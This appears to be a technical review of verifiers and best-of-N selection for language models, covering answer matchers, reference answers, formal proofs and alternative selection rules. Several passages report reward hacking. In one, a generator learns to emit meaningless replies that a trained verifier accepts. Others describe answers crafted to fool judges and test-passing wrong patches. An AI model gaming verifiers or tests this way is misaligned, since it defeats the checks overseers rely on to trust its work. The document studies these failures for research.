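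A learned verifier is most useful on problems the generator often gets wrong, but its judgement on those problems is likely to be poor if it is no better at solving them than the generator. High accuracy when grading with the reference answer is therefore weak evidence that a model will select well without it. In *Libra*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested judges without giving them reference answers, using 3,740 solutions, half of them correct, to hard mathematics problems. Judges that answered without extended reasoning were right 55% to 69% of the time, and existing reasoning models were right 74% to 79% of the time.

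Having the judge solve the problem first only partly replaces a reference. According to *Do Before You Judge* (2025), skill at answering normally correlates only weakly with skill at judging, but the correlation rises by 0.35 on average when the judge writes its own reference answer. The judge then relies more on its own answer, which helps if that answer is right. In Krumdick and colleagues' tests with pairs of responses, GPT-4o's own answers raised its kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it had got wrong.

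Another way to use fewer reference answers is to collect a few and use them to correct the bias in a large number of judgements made without them. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that this method can't reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades.

Reference answers are also less useful when a task has many acceptable outputs. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found that a judge given a reference summary tended to flag correct sentences in other summaries as errors. A plausible explanation is that a good summary can include a fact that the reference leaves out. However, the effect was statistically significant under only one of the paper's two scoring methods.

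### When the reference answer is wrong

Reference answers can contain many errors. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for their MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result through invalid reasoning. Gupta and Joshi cite an error rate of 11% for the reference solutions to the HumanEval programming tasks.

A wrong reference can be worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues edited human-written answers so that they looked the same but reached a different result. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement across the judges fell to 0.21 with these references, compared with 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with an answer to an unrelated question. The judges mostly rejected correct responses because they didn't match the reference. When the references were GPT-4o's own answers, which people had confirmed were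 correct, agreement on these questions was 0.61, close to the 0.69 with human-written ones. It may therefore be enough for people to check a model's answers rather than write new ones.

Judges don't always follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct references with false ones and told 13 judges to grade against whatever reference they saw. For one question about a goalkeeper, it replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. Half of the candidate answers matched the new reference. The table shows accuracy on a set of science questions, where following the reference counts as correct.

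| Judge | Original reference | False reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, with extended reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges often rejected an answer that matched the false reference because it contradicted what they had learned in training. When the false reference agreed with a judge's mistaken belief, the judge lost almost no accuracy. Stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's accuracy loss from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66. Less absurd false references caused smaller losses.

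Lee and colleagues count it as a failure when a judge overrides the reference, but Krumdick and colleagues saw judges grade a response correctly by overriding a wrong reference. Whether overriding helps depends on how accurate the answer key is. If the key is sound, a judge that overrides it will reject correct answers to the questions the judge gets wrong itself, and these may be the questions a benchmark most needs to grade properly. If the key has many errors, it would be safer to have the judge report each conflict to a person than to let it resolve the conflict without telling anyone.

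### Rule-based matchers reject correct answers

The grader that takes the least compute is a program that extracts the final answer, puts it in a standard form and compares it with the reference. Better programs recognise that 1/2 equals 0.5. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used programs of this kind on answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset.

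Many of the missed answers differ from the reference only in form. A matcher may reject 180 minutes when the reference is 3 hours, or 90° when it is 0.5π. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the matcher rejected an infinite product that differed from the reference only in whether the index was called n or m.

Stronger generators are affected more by these errors because they solve harder problems, whose answers take more complicated forms. A rule-based matcher can therefore understate the advantage of a better model. An audit that Gupta and Joshi cite tested four matcher configurations on reference answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms, and the acceptance rate ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Changing only how the final answer is extracted can shift a model's MATH score by up to 10 points. Many differences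 between selection methods are smaller than that, so accuracies are hard to compare across papers that use different graders.

Majority vote needs the same kind of matching, because it counts equivalent answers together. Suppose four of eight candidates are correct, but two write the answer as a fraction and two as a decimal, while three others share a wrong answer. If the matcher treats the two forms as different answers, the wrong answer wins by three votes to two. Some of a learned verifier's apparent lead over majority vote could come from such matching errors.

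A language model can group equivalent answers instead, but its judgements may be inconsistent. Aggarwal and colleagues found cases where the model called answer A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C, but not A to C. They used the remaining answers to settle such conflicts and kept a majority answer only if at least five of eight candidates agreed.

Rule-based matchers aren't always as safe as their 99% precision suggests. The same audit found one that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. Aggarwal and colleagues collected cases in which a popular matcher, math-verify, disagreed with OpenAI's o3 about matrices, piecewise functions and other complex answers. They drew equal numbers of each kind of disagreement, and o3 was right in 94% of the 168 cases that remained after human annotation. The published precision and recall imply that math-verify wrongly accepted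 88 answers and wrongly rejected 70. These counts show that false positives are a real problem for complex answers, but they don't give math-verify's overall error rate because the team chose only disagreements.

### Model-based matchers accept too much

Language models are better than rule-based matching at recognising answers in unfamiliar forms. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) compared graders on four answer-matching benchmarks. On average, exact text matching was right 57% of the time, math-verify 66%, and GPT-5.4 Mini with a standard prompt 91%. The paper's own system reached 93% by adding narrow rules for recurring errors and using the model for everything else.

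In some of the remaining cases, a grader has to read the question to decide whether an answer is correct, and two careful people might disagree. For example, 1 + 3.14 is wrong if a problem asks for the exact value 1 + π, but it may be acceptable in an engineering problem that expects rounding.

The flexibility of model-based matchers also makes them easier to fool. Even replies with no content have passed judges that could see the reference answer. Huang and colleagues measured this by pairing 471 problems with 13 kinds of wrong answer designed to mislead a judge. A Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters accepted one kind 78% of the time. Larger models were usually harder to fool, but specialised training could undo this advantage. A general Qwen model with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2% of the misleading answers on average, while a mathematics version of the same size accepted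 12.0%.

Discriminative verifiers, which give a verdict without writing out any reasoning, did much better than generative ones. The more accurate of the two tested accepted at most about 1% of any main kind of misleading answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer can steer the reasoning a generative verifier writes before its verdict.

Accuracy on ordinary answers didn't predict this weakness. Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generative verifier to judge whether answers matched the reference. It recognised 62% of the correct answers that a rule-based matcher had missed, up from 49% before training. They then used it to reward a 7-billion-parameter generator during training. At regular intervals, GPT-4o independently graded the generator's answers to 1,000 of the training problems. The reward and GPT-4o's grades stayed close for about 450 steps. After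 that the reward jumped, while GPT-4o's grades eventually fell steeply, because the generator had learned to produce meaningless replies that the verifier accepted.

Before this extra training, the verifier caused no such collapse, although it also accepted many of the misleading answers in the 471-problem test. The team suspects that the generator was too weak to find the verifier's faults. A discriminative verifier stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout.

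Aggarwal and colleagues got a similar result with another small verifier, which agreed with people in 83% of their 168 difficult cases. When they used it to train a generator on complex mathematical answers, the generator's average score on their tests fell from 13.3% to 9.5%. The same training with a much stronger verifier raised the average to 31.8%. On a dataset with mostly numerical answers, the choice of verifier changed the score by less than two points.

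Empty or meaningless replies are less of a risk in best-of-N, unless developers have already trained the generator against a similar verifier.

Huang and colleagues recommend a hybrid in which a language model reviews only the answers that the rule-based matcher rejects. This recognised about three percentage points more of the correct answers while keeping precision above 98%. With an untrained model as the second stage, a generator trained with the hybrid averaged 57.3% accuracy, against 55.0% with rules alone. But the rules reject nearly every wrong answer, so the model reviews nearly all of them, and the hybrid has almost all of the model's false positives. The training run that collapsed after 450 steps used this design.

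Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more for training than how often errors occur. Random errors mostly slow learning, while a false positive that the generator can learn to trigger may ruin training even if it is rare at first. Similarly, the earlier result for selection was that rare errors do the most harm if they reliably get the highest scores.

### Unit tests and formal proofs

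Some checks work without a reference answer, so a system can use them to select candidates for new problems. The most common are unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check the results. Incomplete tests limit what resampling can achieve, and larger software projects have this problem too. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, an attacker allowed repeated attempts was able to find a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong for 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks.

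Having a language model write more tests may replace one type of error with another. When models wrote tests to fill gaps in existing tests, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the correct reference patch. A developer can catch this mistake on a benchmark, which has a reference patch, but not on a new task.

Formal proof checkers come closest to a verifier without false positives. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a user writes both a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The kernel won't accept an invalid proof, however convincing it looks and however many candidates a generator writes. In the formula for accept-or-reject verifiers, f is zero, so more candidates can only help.

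That guarantee covers the theorem as written in Lean, which may differ from the problem someone wanted to solve. Suppose the task is to prove that a certain difference a − b is never negative. If the Lean version treats a and b as natural numbers, subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The theorem is then trivially true for any a and b, and proving it doesn't solve the original problem. A mistranslation can also make a true claim impossible to prove, and the kernel then rejects every attempt.

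Such mistakes occur in published benchmarks. An audit of five benchmarks, cited by Gupta and Joshi, reported 4,833 faults, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. These included theorems with no real content, which inflate scores, and unprovable theorems, which lower them. The risk is greater when a model translates each answer into a formal statement before proving it. One such system had a precision of 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

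Selection can make mistranslations more common among accepted answers. If a system writes a new formal statement for every candidate and keeps the ones it can prove, it will favour statements that are too easy. Developers can avoid this by writing the statement once, having a person check it against the original problem, and letting the generator vary only the proof.

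## Can a different selection rule limit the damage?

A different selection rule can largely prevent true quality from falling as N grows, but gains over best-of-N with a well-chosen N are smaller and less certain. The rules below choose among complete answers, unlike the remedies for step-level search described earlier. Most rely less on the single highest score by sampling among high-scoring candidates, lowering suspicious scores or adding votes.

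### How much can best-of-N lose?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare the selected answer with what a better model would write for the same prompt. The loss, or regret, is the difference in expected true quality, here on a scale from 0 to 1. It depends on two quantities:

- **The average error, ε.** Take the squared difference between score and true quality, average it over the generator's own answers, and take the square root.
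- **The coverage coefficient, C.** This is how many times more often the better model writes its answers than the generator does, averaged over the better model's answers. It is not the same as coverage in the sense of pass@N.

Suppose the generator is right 5% of the time, and the better model writes the same correct answers in the same proportions but no wrong ones. It then writes each correct answer 20 times as often as the generator does, so C is 20.

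Huang and colleagues prove that every selection rule has a worst case in which the loss is at least ¼ε√C. With C = 20 and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 0.11. Best-of-N has a larger worst-case loss. One part of its loss shrinks roughly as C/N, because a bigger pool is more likely to contain a good answer, but another part can grow as ε√N.

The growth occurs because a small average error allows large errors on rare answers. Suppose one answer in N is worse than the rest by d, but the reward model scores it slightly above them. The average squared error is then about d²/N, so a root-mean-square error of ε allows d to be as large as ε√N. A pool of N candidates contains at least one such answer about 63% of the time, and best-of-N returns it. With ε = 0.02, the rare answer can be worse by 0.2 when N is 100 and by 0.63 when N is 1,000.

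Each N has its own worst case, so the loss from one particular reward model need not grow forever. In the case built for 100 candidates, the expected loss is about 0.13, and sampling more candidates can raise it only to 0.2. The worst-case loss also can't grow faster than √N, because best-of-N returns any given answer at most N times as often as the generator writes it. The average squared error of the returned answers is therefore at most N times ε².

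Even with the best N, the worst-case loss of best-of-N shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while the loss of the best possible rule shrinks as ε. If ε is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, leaving out C and constant factors. Best-of-N matches the better rate, up to a logarithmic factor, when the better model doesn't write any single answer vastly more often than the generator does. Problems with only right and wrong answers meet this condition if the generator solves them reasonably often. In the example above, the better model writes each correct answer 20 times as often as the generator does.

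### Pessimistic rejection sampling

Huang and colleagues propose a rule that reaches the better rate in general. It uses a parameter β, which sets how cautious the selection is:

1. Sample N candidates and score them.
2. Find the threshold τ for which the scores exceed τ by β on average, counting every score below τ as an excess of zero.
3. Go through a second set of N candidates. Reject any candidate that scores below τ, and accept one with a higher score r with probability (r − τ)/(1 − τ). Return the first one accepted.
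4. If the rule accepts none of them, return one further sample without selection.

The table shows roughly how often the rule returns each of five invented candidates, which have scores from 0.9 down to 0.2.

| β | Threshold τ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 45% | 35% | 15% | 5% | 0% |

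With a small β, the rule behaves like best-of-N. A larger β spreads the choice over more candidates, so one inflated score does less harm.

The rule's main advantage is that, however large N becomes, it returns no answer more than about 1/β times as often as the generator writes it. For best-of-N, this limit is N. The best β is ε/√C, which is about 0.02 in the example with C = 20 and ε = 0.1. The rule then needs roughly 45 candidates, times a logarithmic factor. Developers seldom know ε or C, so they have to tune β on problems where they can measure true quality. The guarantee only sets a minimum for quality, so quality that starts above this minimum can still fall as N grows.

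Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic rule on mathematics and science questions, with four reward models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. On GSM8K, with Phi-3-Mini as the generator and the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single sample, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy slightly more than the pessimistic rule did, by 13.1% against 12.4%.

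The pessimistic rule had a higher average than best-of-N in eight of 12 combinations of reward model and test set, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic rule, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each combination but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They suspect that the gains were small because all the tests used right-or-wrong scoring, under which their theory predicts that best-of-N does well.

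### Soft best-of-N and best-of-Poisson

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain the rise and fall of true quality much as Gui and colleagues do: a larger N moves the winner towards the top of the ranking, where quality may be lower.

The theorem by Khalaf and colleagues is too broad in allowing at most one turning point for any bounded measure of true quality. In the earlier example of convincing errors, suppose one candidate in 100,000 is correct and scores higher than even those errors. Best-of-N accuracy is then 93% with 12 candidates, under 2% with 1,000 and over 99.9% with a million, so the curve turns twice. To guarantee at most one turning point, one must also assume that true quality changes direction at most once along the reward model's ranking.

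Soft best-of-N draws one of the N candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. With λ = 5, the five candidates in the table above would have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 11%, 7% and 2%. Khalaf and colleagues call this hedging, because the system doesn't always choose the top-scoring candidate.

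Best-of-Poisson returns the highest-scoring of n candidates, where n is one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. If u is a position in the ranking from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), the winner of n candidates falls below u with probability uⁿ. Averaging over n gives u·exp(μ(u − 1)).

Best-of-Poisson has one adjustable number, μ, and produces almost the distribution that gives the highest expected verifier score for a given KL divergence from the generator. When the scores are uniformly distributed, the two distributions' KL divergences from the generator differ by at most 0.007 nats for the same expected score. The trade-off is nearly optimal only for the verifier's score, and true quality still falls if μ is too large.

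Huang and colleagues show that this trade-off isn't always the right target. The distribution it approximates weights answers exponentially by score, and in some cases no setting of that weighting reaches the best possible rate for true quality.

Khalaf and colleagues choose N, λ or μ with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It takes a sample of outputs with both a verifier score and a measurement of true quality, converts the scores to ranks, and finds the setting at which stronger selection stops improving true quality. For soft best-of-N, this is the λ at which rank and true quality are no longer correlated among the outputs the rule would select.

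The measurements can come from a stronger judge that would be too expensive to run on every request. Khalaf and colleagues describe the calibration as something done once, but it will probably need repeating if the prompts or the generator change. A developer could also use the measurements to find the best N for ordinary best-of-N.

In one test, the team made the verifier's scores misleading for the top 5% of 60,000 answers to a single prompt. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft best-of-N improved average true quality by 10% over best-of-N. In a second test, with the gold-model design described earlier, soft best-of-N reached peak quality and avoided the later decline. When a reward model was wrong at every level of selection, the best λ was zero, which means not selecting at all.

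Results in robotics are less encouraging. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests soft best-of-N on models that control robots, using 75 candidate actions and scoring safety and task success separately. No single setting was best on both measures for every type of verifier error, and the paper describes the improvement as modest.

A fixed setting also ignores differences between prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the selection for each prompt by estimating how thick the upper tail of the scores is. This may help if thick tails usually come from large errors. But it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the top candidates are excellent or overrated, which may be why Gui and colleagues couldn't predict harmful selection from the scores.

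### Penalising unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* still picks the answer with the highest score but first lowers the scores of answers that look unfamiliar. To detect them, the team trained a small network on ordinary answers from the generator, which needed no labels, to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of each answer. The network should do well on similar answers and badly on unusual ones, so its prediction error serves to measure unfamiliarity. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score.

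The main experiment used Llama 3.2 3B as the generator and a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K problems but also tested it on MATH-500 and on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. Each cell shows peak accuracy followed by accuracy at 512 candidates, in percent.

| Test set | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
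| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combination removed most of the decline and raised the peak by 3.3 points. But always choosing the most familiar answer, with no reward model, beat the reward model alone on all three sets and beat the combination on the two harder ones. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can limit the damage from a poor verifier, but it gives less evidence about what the penalty would add to a good one.

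One example suggests that part of the gain came from formatting. On an arithmetic word problem, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, gave 50 instead of 100, and omitted the marker that the prompt required before the final answer. The penalty moved it to 996th place. On a different problem, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first. If unfamiliar answers are often just badly formatted, a simple format check might produce some of the same improvement.

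The penalty worked well over a range of strengths, and it takes about as much computation as scoring the answers. Larger networks had about half the prediction error of small ones but gave lower accuracy, probably because they also reproduced unfamiliar answers well. Replacing the reward model's representation with that of a random network removed most of the penalty's benefit.

The method assumes that badly overrated answers are unusual. It can't detect a mistake that the generator makes all the time, and it may reject an unusual answer that is better than the rest.

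### Is best-of-N good enough when judged by win rate?

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the case against best-of-N depends on how success is measured. Huang and colleagues used average true quality. For chatbot answers, researchers can observe only which of two answers people prefer, not a true quality score. Sriraman and Block therefore use the win rate, the probability that the selected answer is better than a random one from the generator, with ties counting as half.

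The verifier's error is again the share of random pairs of answers that it puts in the wrong order. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, the loss in win rate from reward hacking is at most N times this share. If the verifier misorders 0.5% of pairs, the limit is about 5 percentage points with 10 candidates and 50 with 100. A second part of the loss comes from the chance that the pool doesn't contain a good enough answer, and it shrinks as N grows.

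If N is chosen optimally, best-of-N comes within a logarithmic factor of the best win-rate guarantee that any rule can offer. This differs from Huang and colleagues' conclusion because a rare, terrible answer can greatly reduce average quality but loses only one comparison. On win rate, the pessimistic rule can be far worse than a simpler alternative.

That alternative is to sample N candidates, keep the best N/M of them, and return one of these at random. With N = 1,000 and M = 20, the system picks one of the top 50. Selection is about as strong as in best-of-M, and a larger N doesn't make it stronger. The convincing-error example shows the effect. There, 0.5% of candidates outscore every correct answer, the next 30% are correct, and all of the rest are wrong. For a large pool, the accuracies are:

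| M | Candidates kept | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Top 25% | 98% |
| 20 | Top 5% | 90% |
| 100 | Top 1% | 50% |
| 200 | Top 0.5% | 0% |

Best-of-N peaks at 93% in this example and falls below 1% with 1,000 candidates. The simple rule removes the danger of a large N, but a developer still has to choose M, and a bad choice is just as harmful. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the usual method where a decline at large N isn't a concern. They also note that best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly matched or beat the pessimistic rule in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, or needed fewer samples.

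Win rate suits a choice between versions of a summary or a chatbot reply, where people mostly care which one is better, while average quality suits tasks where the size of a mistake matters. Suppose selection makes an answer slightly better 90% of the time, for a gain of 1 point, and dangerous 10% of the time, for a loss of 20. The win rate is 90%, but average quality falls by 1.1 points. For mathematics problems where answers are only right or wrong, the two measures agree up to a constant factor.

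Adding a safety filter may not keep rare, harmful answers from being selected. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that discard candidates a learned filter classifies as unsafe, then return the highest-scoring one that remains. Suppose 10% of candidates are unsafe, and the filter passes 5% of these and all the safe ones. Only about one in 180 of the remaining candidates is unsafe. But if the reward model scores unsafe answers above safe ones, perhaps because they are more detailed, the highest-scoring of 200 remaining candidates will be unsafe 67% of the time.

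### Ensembles of reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, an answer that one of them overrates should get lower scores from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine five reward models:

- **Mean.** Average the five scores.
- **Worst case.** Use the lowest score.
- **Uncertainty-weighted.** Take the mean and subtract a multiple of the variance, so that disagreement lowers the score.

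Suppose all five reward models score a sound answer 0.7, while one scores a bad answer 2.7 and the other four score it 0.3. The bad answer wins on the mean, 0.78 to 0.7, but loses under the worst-case rule, which uses its lowest score of 0.3. It also loses if half the variance is subtracted from the mean as an uncertainty penalty, which lowers its score to 0.32 and leaves the sound answer at 0.7.

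The team also used the gold-model design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and small reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion. In the main test, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no over-optimisation with up to 12,500 candidates. The mean rule over-optimised when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. At the largest pool size, the ensembles' gold scores were up to about 30% better than the single-model average when the labels were clean, and up to 75% better when they were noisy.

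Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained reward models on human preferences and compared two kinds of ensemble. In the first, the models started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random seed for later training. In the second, the team also pretrained each model separately. With up to 64 candidate summaries and models of 3 billion parameters, the summaries selected by a single reward model beat the generator's ordinary output 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The first kind of ensemble reached 87.3% and the second 90%.

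Separate pretraining helps because it makes the errors more varied. Two separately pretrained reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary test data picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time. But pretraining five models is expensive, and the models in these ensembles still shared some biases. Generators trained with the ensembles wrote roughly 50% of chatbot answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data, and their summaries doubled in length. All five reward models favored these habits, so their scores did not reveal the problem.

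The two papers' results differ partly because they tested different things. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-N, while the clearest failures in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments came from training, which puts more optimisation pressure on a reward model than selection does. The gold model may also have shared some of the ensemble's biases. It is safer to conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking in selection but don't eliminate it.

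### Combining votes with scores

When candidates have short final answers that a program can compare, voting on the answer adds information that doesn't depend on the verifier. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues let the top-ranked solutions vote, and later methods combine votes and scores in other ways.

Montgomery and colleagues tested a rule called pessimistic verification alongside the weighted vote described earlier. For each final answer, it takes the average verifier score of the n candidates that reach it and subtracts

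α × ln N / (n + 1).

The penalty is largest for answers that appear least often. With N = 32 and α = 0.5, it lowers the score of an answer that appears once from 0.95 to 0.08. An answer that appears 20 times with an average score of 0.60 drops only to 0.52, so it wins. The table shows accuracy with 32 candidates, in percent.

| Rule | AIME 2024 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
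| Best-of-N | 79.1 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Both combined rules beat both simple ones on every set, including GPQA, which has science questions, while the verifier was trained on math. They beat majority vote by only 0.5 to 2.2 points, but the verifier also uses little compute.

*Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) describes a simpler combination. It returns the most common answer if at least half of the candidates agree on it, and otherwise the answer with the best score from a step verifier. This limits the verifier's influence to problems where the vote is unclear, but the verifier can't correct a wrong answer that at least half of the candidates share.

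Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, start from the observation that best-of-N is itself random, because a new pool may produce a different winner. On about 175 of 500 mathematics problems, best-of-64 was right between 10% and 90% of the time. In many such cases the correct answer is still the most likely winner, so a vote among the winners of many pools would find it. Sampling many pools would be expensive, so the method reuses one:

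1. Sample N candidates and score them.
2. Draw m of them at random, with repeats allowed and m much smaller than N, and record the final answer of the highest-scoring one.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and return the most common recorded answer.

The repeats need no new text or scores, so they take almost no extra compute. The subsets have to be small because the overall top candidate wins every subset that contains it. If m equalled N, that candidate would appear in about 63% of subsets and would always win the vote. With N = 64 and m = 8, it appears in only 12%.

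In the convincing-error example, about 86% of subsets of 31 candidates contain no convincing error, so the correct answer wins easily even with a pool of 1,000. In tests with three generators, two reward models and five benchmarks, the method beat best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations. It fails when a wrong answer is the most likely winner. It also doesn't work for essays, because it needs final answers that can repeat.

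Majority voting has a similar limit. Let p₁ be the probability that the generator gives the correct answer and p₂ the probability of the most common wrong one. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that when p₁ is larger, the chance that this wrong answer beats the correct one is at most

exp(−N(√p₁ − √p₂)²).

With p₁ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.1, this bound is about 4% for 32 candidates. With p₂ = 0.3, it is 49% for 100 candidates and under 0.1% for 1,000. If the wrong answer is the more common one, the same bound applies to the chance that the vote is right, so adding candidates makes failure nearly certain. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that more varied candidates can help best-of-N find a rare correct answer, but they help a vote only if the correct answer becomes the most common.

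Weighting the votes doesn't always help, even with a perfect verifier. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that a weighted vote can have a fixed loss no matter how many candidates are sampled. Suppose that 10% of candidates give an excellent answer worth 1, and 30% give a mediocre answer worth 0.5. The mediocre answer wins because its total weight is 0.15, compared with 0.10 for the excellent one. Best-of-N would return the excellent answer. Votes are therefore most useful when the verifier is unreliable and the generator usually finds the right answer.

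### What each rule can and cannot fix

| Rule | What it assumes | Extra cost | What it cannot fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-N with a tuned N | Test problems resemble real use | Measuring true quality once | Prompts that need a very different N |
| Pessimistic rejection sampling | The verifier's average error is small and β suits it | Tuning β; possibly a second set of samples | Errors shared by many high-scoring answers |
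| Soft best-of-N and best-of-Poisson | One setting suits most prompts | Measuring true quality once | A verifier that ranks most answers badly |
| Penalty for unfamiliar answers | Overrated answers look unusual | Training a small network; about twice the scoring | Familiar mistakes |
| Random choice from the top N/M | The verifier misorders few pairs and M suits it | Tuning M | Rare answers that do great harm |
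| Ensemble of reward models | The models make different errors | Training and running several models | Biases that all the models share |
| Votes combined with scores | Final answers can be compared, and the correct one is fairly common | Very little | A common wrong answer that the verifier also prefers |

None of these rules helps when the verifier and most of the candidates make the same mistake. In the earlier question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or 6, suppose that 60% of candidates count the common multiples twice and answer 41, while 30% correctly answer 33. The verifier misses the double counting and scores the 41 answers at 0.9 and the 33 answers at 0.8.

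Best-of-N, majority vote and every combination of the two return the wrong answer, 41. Rules that sample among high-scoring answers return 41 more often than the correct answer, 33. Penalising unfamiliar answers doesn't help because the mistake is common, and an ensemble helps only if some of its members can detect the double counting. Sampling more candidates makes 41 even more likely to be selected. To return 33, the system needs a check that doesn't make the same mistake, such as a short program that tests each number from 1 to 100.

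## How can one tell whether a verifier is good enough?

A verifier is good enough if it rarely gives the highest score to a wrong answer when it scores as many candidates as it will in deployment. Average accuracy on benchmarks such as ProcessBench and PRMBench doesn't measure this, because best-of-N depends mainly on the verifier's mistakes among the top-scoring candidates.

### Three verifiers with the same average

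Suppose a generator answers a problem correctly 30% of the time, and three invented verifiers score its answers:

- The lenient verifier gives a high score to 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and a low score to the rest.
- The strict verifier gives a high score to 60% of correct answers and to no wrong ones.
- The gullible verifier scores 10% of wrong answers above everything else. About 78% of correct answers come next, and all other answers tie for last.

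All three verifiers rank a random correct answer above a random wrong one 80% of the time, if a tie counts as half. The table shows best-of-N accuracy when the system breaks ties at random.

| N | Lenient | Strict | Gullible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 4 | 55% | 61% | 54% |
| 16 | 63% | 96% | 31% |
| 64 | 63% | over 99.9% | 1% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve can distinguish these verifiers, which a test with one or two candidates can't do. The curve plots the true positive rate T (the share of correct answers accepted) against the false positive rate F (the share of wrong answers accepted) as the acceptance threshold is lowered from a level where the verifier accepts nothing to one where it accepts everything. The area under the curve is the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, and it is 0.8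 for all three verifiers.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that the ROC curve and the generator's accuracy p fully determine best-of-N accuracy on a problem. It equals

1 − N(1 − p) ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF, where ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)).

This is because a wrong answer that scores below a share F of the other wrong answers scores above a share ψ(F) of all candidates, so it beats the N − 1 others with probability ψ(F)^(N−1). The chance that a wrong answer wins is the average of this probability over the wrong answers, multiplied by their expected number, N(1 − p).

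With two candidates, only the area A under the curve matters, and the gain over a single sample is p(1 − p)(2A − 1). As N grows, ψ(F)^(N−1) becomes negligible except near F = 0, where the curve begins. If the curve leaves the origin with slope m, accuracy approaches

mp / (mp + 1 − p).

The lenient verifier's curve starts with a slope of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which gives the 63% in the table. The strict verifier's curve starts vertical, so its limit is 100%, and the gullible verifier's starts flat, so its limit is zero. Accuracy can fall as N grows only if the curve gets steeper somewhere to the right of the origin, as the gullible verifier's does.

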